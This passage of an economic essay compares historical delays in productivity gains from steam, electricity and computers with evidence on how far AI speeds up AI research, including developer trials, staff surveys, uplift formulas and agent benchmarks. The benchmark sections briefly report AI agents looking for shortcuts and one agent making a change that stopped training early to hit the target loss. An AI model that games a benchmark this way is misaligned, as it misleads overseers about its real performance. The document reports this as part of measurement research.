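The peak in steam's contribution to productivity growth began about 80 years after Watt's patent, and railways accounted for more than half of it. Early engines used too much fuel to be worthwhile in most places. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower, compared with 5 pounds for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 for those of the early twentieth. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, and they did not pay in textile mills until the 1840s.

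With electricity, the delay had more to do with factory layout. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how a steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or factory.

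The first factories to use electric motors, in the 1880s and 1890s, usually put them where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Manufacturers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor, which made the shafts unnecessary. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), removing the shafts let manufacturers build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines so that materials flowed smoothly, and alter one department without stopping the others.

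Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Devine's figures also show that output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. This fits the idea that manufacturers had finally learned to use their equipment well.

Electricity was only one cause of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer, which suited the new factories. British manufacturing also electrified between the wars, but its TFP growth rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year.

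In 1987 Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1998) reports that American total factor productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 0.2 percent a year after that. In 1990 the economist Paul David offered electricity as a precedent. Electrification did not begin to raise manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. Even then, only slightly more than half of the capacity for driving machinery had been electrified.

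Productivity growth picked up soon afterwards. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, found that output per hour grew by nearly 2.7 percent a year between 1996 and 1999, compared with about 1.6 percent between 1991 and 1995. They attributed almost half a percentage point of the increase to businesses using more computers, software and communication equipment, and another quarter of a point to computer and chip makers becoming more efficient. Together these accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

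Other economists using similar data disagreed about how much computers had contributed. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh estimated that computer hardware added 0.36 points a year to output growth in 1996–98, about double its earlier contribution, whereas Oliner and Sichel estimated about 0.6 points for 1996–99. Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate was lower partly because they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive. Michael Kiley assumed that installing computers badly disrupts a firm's work, and he estimated a negative contribution. Robert Gordon initially attributed all of the lasting part of the acceleration to computer manufacturing and none of it to the use of computers elsewhere.

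### Four causes of delay

The simplest cause is that a new technology starts as a tiny part of the economy. Steam horsepower per worker grew about as fast in 1760–1800 (4.3 percent a year) as in 1870–1910 (3.9 percent). But income from steam engines was only 0.1 percent of national income in the earlier period, compared with 2.2 percent in the later one, so the growth in steam power added 0.004 percentage points a year to productivity growth at first and 0.09 later. Similarly, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year in the early 1990s, but its share of income was 1.4 percent, so it added only about a quarter of a percentage point to output growth. In such cases, productivity data that show little effect can be accurate, because the effect is small.

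The share stays small for longer if the technology spreads slowly. Steam did not catch up with water power in Britain until 1830, because water remained cheaper for many uses. Owners of working water- and steam-powered factories likewise had little reason to scrap them for electric ones.

A technology can also spread widely and still do little for productivity because firms haven't made the complementary investments, such as new buildings, procedures and training. The factories that attached motors to their old shafts had this problem, and more motors alone would not have helped them much.

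Mismeasurement may hide productivity gains that a technology is already producing. Triplett points out that finance and insurance used computers heavily, but economists cannot agree on how to define those industries' output. The J-curve is also a form of mismeasurement, since it comes from unrecorded investment.

These causes call for different evidence. An analyst can check for a small share with spending data, for slow diffusion with adoption data, and for missing complementary investment by looking at how people organise their work. Mismeasurement is the hardest to rule out, so it can easily become an excuse for missing productivity gains.

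### Perhaps the effect was small

The history also supports the less hopeful reading that some famous technologies never contributed much. Crafts finds that steam was never important enough to dominate British growth. Even its estimated peak contribution of 0.41 percentage points a year may be too high. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued for leaving out the contribution from additional equipment, because the money spent on it would have earned a normal return elsewhere. Counting only the efficiency gains would lower the peak to 0.21 points.

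By comparison, information technology was already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 1974–90, when Solow couldn't see it in the statistics. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests the real puzzle is why economists expected more from computers so soon. Neither estimate includes spillovers, such as new ways of organising work that raised productivity elsewhere, so both could be too low.

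Triplett doubted that electricity was a useful guide to computers. The price of computing power had fallen more than 2,000-fold in about 45 years, while electricity began to get cheaper only in its fourth decade. Cheap computers therefore replaced old calculating machines quickly, and many later uses were worth little because people had computerised the most valuable tasks first. Productivity growth was already accelerating when Triplett wrote, but Oliner and Sichel could explain most of the acceleration by the growing stock of equipment and faster progress in making chips. The acceleration does not show that firms had finally reorganised around computers, as factories had around motors.

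Triplett also warned against treating a larger number of new things as a faster rate of progress. In an economy with 100 products, introducing ten new ones in a year is 10 percent growth. A decade later, firms would need to introduce 26 a year to keep up that rate. Similarly, an AI company could make more discoveries every year without its research speeding up.

The historical examples are also subject to selection bias, because economists mostly choose technologies that eventually transformed the economy. These examples show that a long delay is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often a technology with no visible effect goes on to have a large one.

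### American productivity since 2022

US productivity growth has picked up recently, so AI's delay may already be over. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, August 2026), the economist Chad Syverson reports that output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted for a decade, income per head would be about 7 percent higher than at the old rate. The pickup is smaller than the one in 1995–2004, when growth reached nearly 3 percent.

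Syverson thinks the timing makes it unlikely that AI alone started the pickup in productivity. Investment in AI was still small relative to the economy when the pickup began, and generative AI came into mainstream use only from late 2022. People were also changing jobs and starting businesses at a higher rate as the country emerged from the pandemic, which could have raised productivity. AI may be contributing now, since AI investment was clearly visible in the national figures by 2025.

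Syverson also found that productivity growth had risen more in the sectors that used AI most, but the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. Leaving out retail, which had a large productivity gain despite using little AI, more than doubled the correlation. But Syverson warns against putting much weight on a result that depends on ignoring one sector. Even a clear link would be evidence about the use of AI across the economy, not about the pace of AI research.

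### Does the analogy fit AI companies?

Some causes of delay should matter less in AI research than they did in factories. AI companies build the tools they use, so their staff can start using a new model before its release and adapt it to their own work. Adoption has also been far faster. The median researcher at OpenAI went from hardly using coding agents to using them heavily within about six months, whereas steam took about 60 years after Watt's patent to catch up with water power.

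AI research is digital, so reorganising it rarely requires a new building. A company can also move chips from one kind of work to another within a week, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it restricted use of its Astra model.

The small-share explanation may already be out of date too. Rough estimates from OpenAI's usage figures put internal inference at about 5 to 19 percent of research spending, far above computer hardware's share of income in the early 1990s.

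Other delays could remain, including the time it takes to reorganise research. A company that gives each researcher a coding agent but keeps the same approval steps and queues for computer time is acting much like the factory owners who attached a motor to the old shafts. It may have to redesign projects so that agents can run many experiments at once, and it will need enough chips for those experiments.

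Someone also has to check the results. Suppose an experiment takes four days to prepare and one day to check. Agents cut the preparation to half a day, but their mistakes are harder to spot, so checking now takes two days. The total falls from five days to two and a half. Preparation is eight times as fast, but the whole job is only twice as fast until the company finds a better way to check the work.

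Customers usually don't benefit from better algorithms until after the next large training run. For example, a company's researchers might become 25 percent faster on 1 January. If the company starts its next training run on 1 July, trains the model for three months and tests it for two, it releases the model on 1 December. That is 11 months after the speedup began, but the model includes only the extra progress from the first six months. If the company's algorithms normally improve by 0.55 in log terms every six months, the extra gain is 0.14, which is worth less than one point on the ECI.

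Small-scale experiments inside the company could reveal some of this gain much earlier, but they would miss improvements that help only in large training runs. Outsiders would have to wait for released models, and random variation in the scores would delay them further.

The delays in AI research therefore seem more likely to last months or a few years than decades. This is a judgement based on how AI companies work, not on measured delays inside them.

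### What a null result would mean

History shows that Google DeepMind's October 2026 finding of no significant acceleration doesn't rule out large gains later, but the finding doesn't make them more likely either. David and Wright made the same distinction about computers in 1999. They thought it reasonable to say it was "too early to be disappointed", but not to predict that a surge must follow.

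Some invented numbers illustrate how much a null result should change someone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will eventually speed up research a great deal. Because of the delays, the chance of finding no effect this early is 80 percent even if that speedup is coming, compared with 95 percent if it isn't, allowing for the occasional false alarm. After a null result, the observer should lower the probability of a large eventual speedup from 50 to about 46 percent.

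The null result is weak evidence against later gains because it was likely whether or not gains were coming. It would be evidence for later gains only if it were more likely when gains are coming than when they aren't. That could happen if a company had moved many researchers from improving algorithms to building tools, but only its staffing records could confirm this.

A null result will become more informative as AI companies have more time to adapt. If a real speedup had only a 30 percent chance of going unnoticed after two more years of heavy use, a null result would lower the same 50 percent initial probability of a speedup to about 24 percent.

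## How much faster does AI make researchers, and how much of that reaches overall progress?

Uplift should be measurable sooner than a faster pace of progress, because measuring it doesn't require waiting for the next training run. An experimenter can let people use AI on some tasks but not on others, and compare how long the tasks take.

### Trials with software developers

The best-known trial of this kind is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed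 (interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting a job into pieces. Earlier field experiments, which counted lines of code, commits or similar units, found gains of 14 to 51 percent, but those counts can rise even if people get no more done. However, these developers knew their projects unusually well and worked to strict quality standards, which gave AI less opportunity to help.

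METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent (interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase).

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

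A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI saves 10 percent of the time on six of them and 80 percent on the other four, so all ten take 31 hours instead of 50, a saving of 38 percent. If the developer withholds those four, the trial will show a saving of only 10 percent. METR thinks that this selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, but those may be the ones that matter most for AI research.

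*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found an average speedup of 6 percent. The speedup was 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained the most. This fits METR's suspicion that the tasks developers didn't submit would have raised the average, but no reanalysis can include those tasks.

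Time savings can also be estimated from work people have already done with AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using a coding agent in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as people actually spent. METR treats these savings as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

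### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys don't require people to work without AI, but they depend on people's ability to judge what would have happened without it. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

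AI can increase researchers' speed more than the value of their work because it changes what they choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week analysing experiments. AI cuts this to 20 hours, but there are no new results to analyse yet, so the researcher spends the other 20 hours making dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, so the researcher is 3.5 times as fast. If the dashboards are worth a tenth as much as the analysis, the work is only 1.1 times as valuable.

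Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more value questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR contacted by email responded, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts.

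Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said staff reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold over working without AI. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Anthropic said it took the result seriously. But when it followed up on early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different.

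In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that "4x" could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI is as useful as having four times as many staff, or that it is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The last is the most demanding, because four people often duplicate work or wait for one another. Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's gain on that definition was about 1.55x.

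Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November 2026, some Anthropic staff were reporting about 12-fold gains from internal models. These reports are informal, so they are weaker evidence about the typical researcher than a proper survey would be.

The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much such reports might overstate the speedup. Developers in the trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce Anthropic's figures of 4 and 12 to 2.7 and 8. But there is little reason to expect the same error at Anthropic, because its staff have far more practice with AI than those developers had, and large gains may be harder to judge than small ones.

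Anthropic used another survey of its staff in a February 2026 risk report as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that the lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45 percent had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

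The wording may also have nudged people towards low answers, since one table included questions about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given higher answers, but not those who had given low ones. It reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

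METR recommends larger samples, neutral wording and questions about value instead of speed. It also suggests asking managers, who have to decide whether AI tools are worth their cost.

### What eight times as much code implies

The earlier example of a researcher who spends 40 percent of the week programming follows a general formula. With *s* for the share of working time that AI affects, and *g* for how many times faster it makes that part:

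overall speed = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/g)

If AI leaves half the work untouched, overall speed can at most double.

The formula assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If that were true, and coding used to take half of researchers' time, Anthropic's staff could have finished at most twice as many projects and so used at most twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so either extra code can partly replace other work, for example when researchers test ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test, or much of the extra code is worth little.

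In July 2026 METR's Thomas Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise would imply if each line were as useful as before. The analysis assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI has not helped with anything else, and that people divide their time to get the most research done. It uses an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily code can replace other work. At zero the two are needed in fixed proportions, and higher values mean that one can more easily stand in for the other. With β for the original share of time spent coding:

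uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

rise in code output = g^σ ÷ uplift^(σ−1)

Kwa set the rise in code output to 8 and solved for the other quantities:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speedup in coding (g) | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | | |
| 0.3 | about 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
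| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would not want much more of it unless it had become extremely quick to write. An eightfold rise in code then implies an enormous speedup in coding, and researchers spend most of the time they save on other things. If code is a good substitute, a fourfold speedup is enough to produce the same rise, because researchers move nearly all their time into coding. The uplift is between about 2.6 and 3.1 in every case.

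This stability is partly a coincidence, because near σ = 1 the elasticity has almost no effect on uplift when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8. The original share of time spent coding matters far more. Kwa set it at one half, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. At σ = 1 the uplift is 8 raised to the power β, so it would be 1.9 if researchers had spent 30 percent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they had spent 70 percent.

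The value of the extra code is also uncertain. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than code in which a mistake would be costly. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers submitted code that was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and uplift falls to about 2.

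Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times by the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code when this rise began, and newer models don't seem much wordier than older ones.

Code that works but has little value is a harder problem. Kwa's colleagues at METR write a lot of it, such as a program that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, useful output has risen 2.7-fold and uplift is only about 1.6. Kwa thinks effects that large are unlikely and estimates an uplift of about 2.5, but notes that others at METR disagree. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers spend coding and checking how much of the new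 code they use.

### Three quantities that determine the effect of AI on research

Bottlenecks also limit whole research programmes. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the effect of AI on any field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold everything else back. (This is not the Jones of the idea production function.)

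If machines become infinitely productive at everything they do, the rate of progress rises by at most:

ceiling = [ρ × (1 − s)]^(−1/b)

Here *s* is the share of research spending that originally went to machines, and ρ (rho) is the share of human tasks that people still do. The strength of bottlenecks, *b*, ranges from near 0, where more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another, to 1, where it can't at all. If *b* is 1 and AI takes over no new tasks, the ceiling is the same as in the time-share formula.

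In Jones's main example, machines receive a third of spending and already do half of all tasks, and *b* is 0.5. These are the resulting increases in the rate of progress, including the finite case calculated from Jones's full formula:

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines become 10 times as productive | Machines become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7-fold | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 2.5-fold | 4-fold |
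| 50% | 4.1-fold | 9-fold |
| 90% | 14-fold | 225-fold |

Making AI infinitely productive at the tasks it already does would achieve less than making it ten times as productive and having it also take over a quarter of the tasks humans still do. This is because the tasks AI can't do soon become the main constraint.

"Machines" here means all research equipment. In a laboratory that depends on microscopes or particle accelerators, even a very capable AI does not make the equipment faster. If AI did only half of the machine tasks in the example and none of the human ones, the rate of progress would rise by only 44 percent, even if the AI were infinitely productive.

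For an AI company, the equipment is mostly chips for experiments. The invented company from earlier spends 60 percent of its research budget on experimental compute. Suppose AI makes all its other research work free and instantaneous, and *b* is 0.5. Progress speeds up 1.7-fold if the company can't get more chips, or 2.8-fold if it can spend the money it saves on chips at the same price. As *b* approaches zero, the limit on the speedup disappears, so the possible speedup depends heavily on how strong this bottleneck is.

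### From uplift to overall progress

Redwood Research thinks the compute bottleneck is fairly weak, at least for increases of less than about 30-fold. It uses this rule:

speedup of algorithmic progress = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experimental compute)^0.45

The exponent on labour plays the same role as labour's share in Solow's accounting. A fourfold labour uplift with no extra compute makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which a labour uplift doesn't speed up. Overall progress is therefore (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour uplift of about 5.3 times.

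Anthropic's system card gives a much smaller effect on overall progress. It estimates that doubling progress would require an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain that staff reported. Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but if it gives algorithms the same two-thirds weight, the estimate implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Anthropic may also be using a weaker definition of a fourfold gain than Redwood Research, which would make their estimates closer than they seem.

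Kwa's comparison with Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress also leaves out training compute. Kwa applies Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 to an uplift of 2.83 and gets a 1.77-fold speedup of research, but this covers only algorithmic progress. After allowing for training compute, overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

Ajeya Cotra of METR does the calculation in reverse, starting from overall progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra, who had no part in that assessment, asks how much AI must have sped up researchers if it caused the doubling.

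For overall progress to double in speed while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the entire speedup has to come from algorithms. They must improve 2.5 times as fast as before if they used to account for two-thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if they accounted for half. Cotra widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's contribution to it are both uncertain.

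To convert faster algorithmic progress into a labour uplift, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times through labour alone then requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times, the square of the speedup.

The result is very sensitive to the exponent. Here is the required uplift for several values, with experimental compute growing as before:

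| Labour exponent | Algorithms 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic's estimate) | 16 | 39 | 81 |
| 0.3 (Redwood Research, low) | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Redwood Research, best guess) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 (Redwood Research, high) | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

With an exponent of 0.7, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in April would nearly be enough to explain the doubling, but with 0.25, even the later figure of 12 would be too small. A low exponent would therefore make it harder to believe that AI labour alone was the cause.

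Cotra raises the estimate from 4–9 to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires an ever larger uplift. The size of this adjustment depends on how long the faster pace has lasted and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose the log of algorithmic efficiency used to rise by 1.1 a year and has risen 2.5 times as fast for the past six months. Efficiency is now 2.3 times as high as it would have been at the old rate. If β and λ in the idea production function are both one, keeping up the faster pace now takes 2.3 times as much research effort as it would have without the extra progress. With a labour exponent of 0.5, this raises the required uplift from 6.3 to about 33. If β is 0.5 and the other values stay the same, the required uplift rises to about 14.

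Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower than 10, but notes that 10 is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report. Neither number is well established, which makes the match less convincing. Under plausible assumptions, the required uplift ranges from about 3-fold to well over 30-fold, and the staff figure comes from a kind of self-assessment that has misled people before.

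## How much research can AI agents do on their own in controlled tests?

In a controlled test, experimenters give an AI agent a research problem and a fixed starting point, and a program scores the result. The experimenters know how much the agent spent, so they can see how much progress each extra dollar bought. Outsiders can't do this for an AI company's own research, because they have to estimate both its inputs and its results.

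### Two years of records on one small model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Contestants all use eight Nvidia H100 chips and have to reach the same loss on the same collection of web text, but they can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records, and the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

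In April 2026 METR sorted these records by how original they were. Simple and moderately difficult changes together made training 21 times as fast, which is nearly 90 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of these changes only involved installing a newer version of a software library. But the contest also produced Muon, a new method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the developers of much larger models later adopted.

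Four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. None of the four came from one of the deeper ideas, although one agent noticed that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months. This is weak evidence that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, because most of the recent human records were no deeper. The public documentation also omits failed attempts, how closely people steered the agents, and what the agents' computation cost.

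### What a one percent speedup costs

METR ran its own test in July to measure those costs. It first estimated how much human work a speedup takes. Two prolific contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that improved training time by 9.8 percent in total. An AI model that read the code for every record gave lower estimates, so METR scaled them up by 58 percent to match the contestants' figures. The result was about 16 hours for each 1 percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

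The estimated hours required hardly rose as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That would put β, which describes how quickly discoveries get harder in the idea production function, near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates are also rough, and they leave out the work of outside researchers whose published ideas the contestants borrowed.

METR then gave agents built on six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. To compare them with people, it used the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The agent does better than the person only with a smaller budget.

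GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to find improvements, but these disappeared when METR timed their programs again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a horizon of $3,300, equal to 22 hours of human work. It achieved a speedup of about 1.5 percent, whereas $10,000 of human work would have produced about 4 percent.

The newer models kept finding improvements as they spent more, but each doubling of the budget added only about as much as the previous one. Experiments took up 70 to 90 percent of the money, and METR thinks its setup wasted much of that spending. But cheaper experiments wouldn't have changed the result much. Even if Opus 4.8 had found its 1.5 percent improvement for free, people could have matched it for about $3,750. The contest's maintainer would also have rejected some of the changes, including one that stopped training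 as soon as the model first reached the target loss.

The horizon depends heavily on the estimated cost of human progress:

| Cost of a 1% speedup by people | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These models are already out of date, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The models' gains levelled off, and that pattern may hold for longer.

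### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower and can reach the whole tree. If *h* is the share of possible improvements within the agent's reach, *x* and *y* are the amounts spent on agents and people, and *a* and *p* are the rates at which each finds improvements, then:

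share of improvements left = h × e^(−ax − py) + (1 − h) × e^(−py)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can. As an illustration, take 100 possible improvements, 30 of them within the agents' reach. Let $10,000 spent on people find about 10 percent of whatever is left, and let agents find the improvements they can reach at ten times that rate:

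| Total spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 19 | 10 | 19 |
| $20,000 | 26 | 18 | 27 |
| $30,000 | 29 | 26 | 34 |
| $40,000 | 29 | 33 | 40 |
| $80,000 | 30 | 55 | 60 |

The agents' expenditure horizon is about $34,000, but the best plan is to switch from agents to people after $13,500. By then most of the easy improvements have been made, and the next dollar buys more progress if it is spent on a person.

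A second agent of the same kind would therefore add little, even if the first did as much as a human researcher. An agent will also look weaker if it starts from a program that other agents have already improved, so horizons measured at different times may not be comparable.

The main implication for a growth account is that a new agent raises efficiency once, and people then keep improving what is left at the same proportional rate as before. A series of these jumps can raise the average pace. If people add 1.1 a year to the log of algorithmic efficiency and four new models a year each add 0.1, the total is 1.5 a year. The pace will keep rising only if the jumps get larger or more frequent.

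Some evidence beyond the speedrun also supports the model. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared agents with 61 human experts on seven AI research tasks in 2024. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high. Cunningham and Shetty also cite an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left running for two days. It tried about 700 changes to a small training program and kept about 20, for a gain of roughly 11 percent. Karpathy called the changes real but not ground-breaking.

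The model covers only agents working alone, not the help that AI gives to people. It also assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements for agents to find. But Muon, a human discovery, came with its own settings to tune, and agents do that sort of work well.

### RSI Bench

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a broader benchmark than the speedrun, which is a single problem. The benchmark, from the AI data company Scale, has 45 tasks in 10 areas of AI research, from choosing training data to making models cheaper to run. For each task, the agent gets a working baseline and at most 12 hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent. Its score is how much of the gap between the baseline and a theoretical best it closes on a hidden test. On one task, the baseline solves 11 percent of problems, so an agent that solves 74 percent closes 71 percent of the gap.

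The best of 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pretraining tasks. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

If that means AI developing its successors without people, the scores support it, but they don't show how much agents could speed up a laboratory where people choose the ideas and decide when to stop.

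A low score can also correspond to a large gain in efficiency. On a pretraining task where the theoretical best is zero loss, closing 6.2 percent of the gap means cutting the loss by 6.2 percent. If, for example, each doubling of training compute cuts the loss by 3.4 percent, a 6.2 percent cut is equivalent to using about 3.6 times as much compute. Zero loss is impossible on ordinary text, which is never fully predictable, so even a perfect researcher would score well below 100.

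### Why other tests look better for AI

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. This more favourable result is compatible with those from RSI Bench, because METR compares models with people, while Scale compares them with a theoretical best. If experts would close only 20 percent of the gap on Scale's tasks, for example, a model that closes 29.7 percent would be ahead of them.

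The choice of tasks also lowers Scale's scores. Its reviewers admit a task only if it is still hard for leading models, so the benchmark excludes much of the work that agents already do well. METR's comparison has a different weakness because it depends on how well a limited number of people did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so METR's trend is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

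Pretraining may be especially hard for agents because testing an idea takes a lot of computation, as Cunningham and Shetty suggested in the spring. Scale's limit of 12 chip-hours allows few experiments, while METR's agents in the speedrun could each use up to about 3,800 chip-hours.

Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

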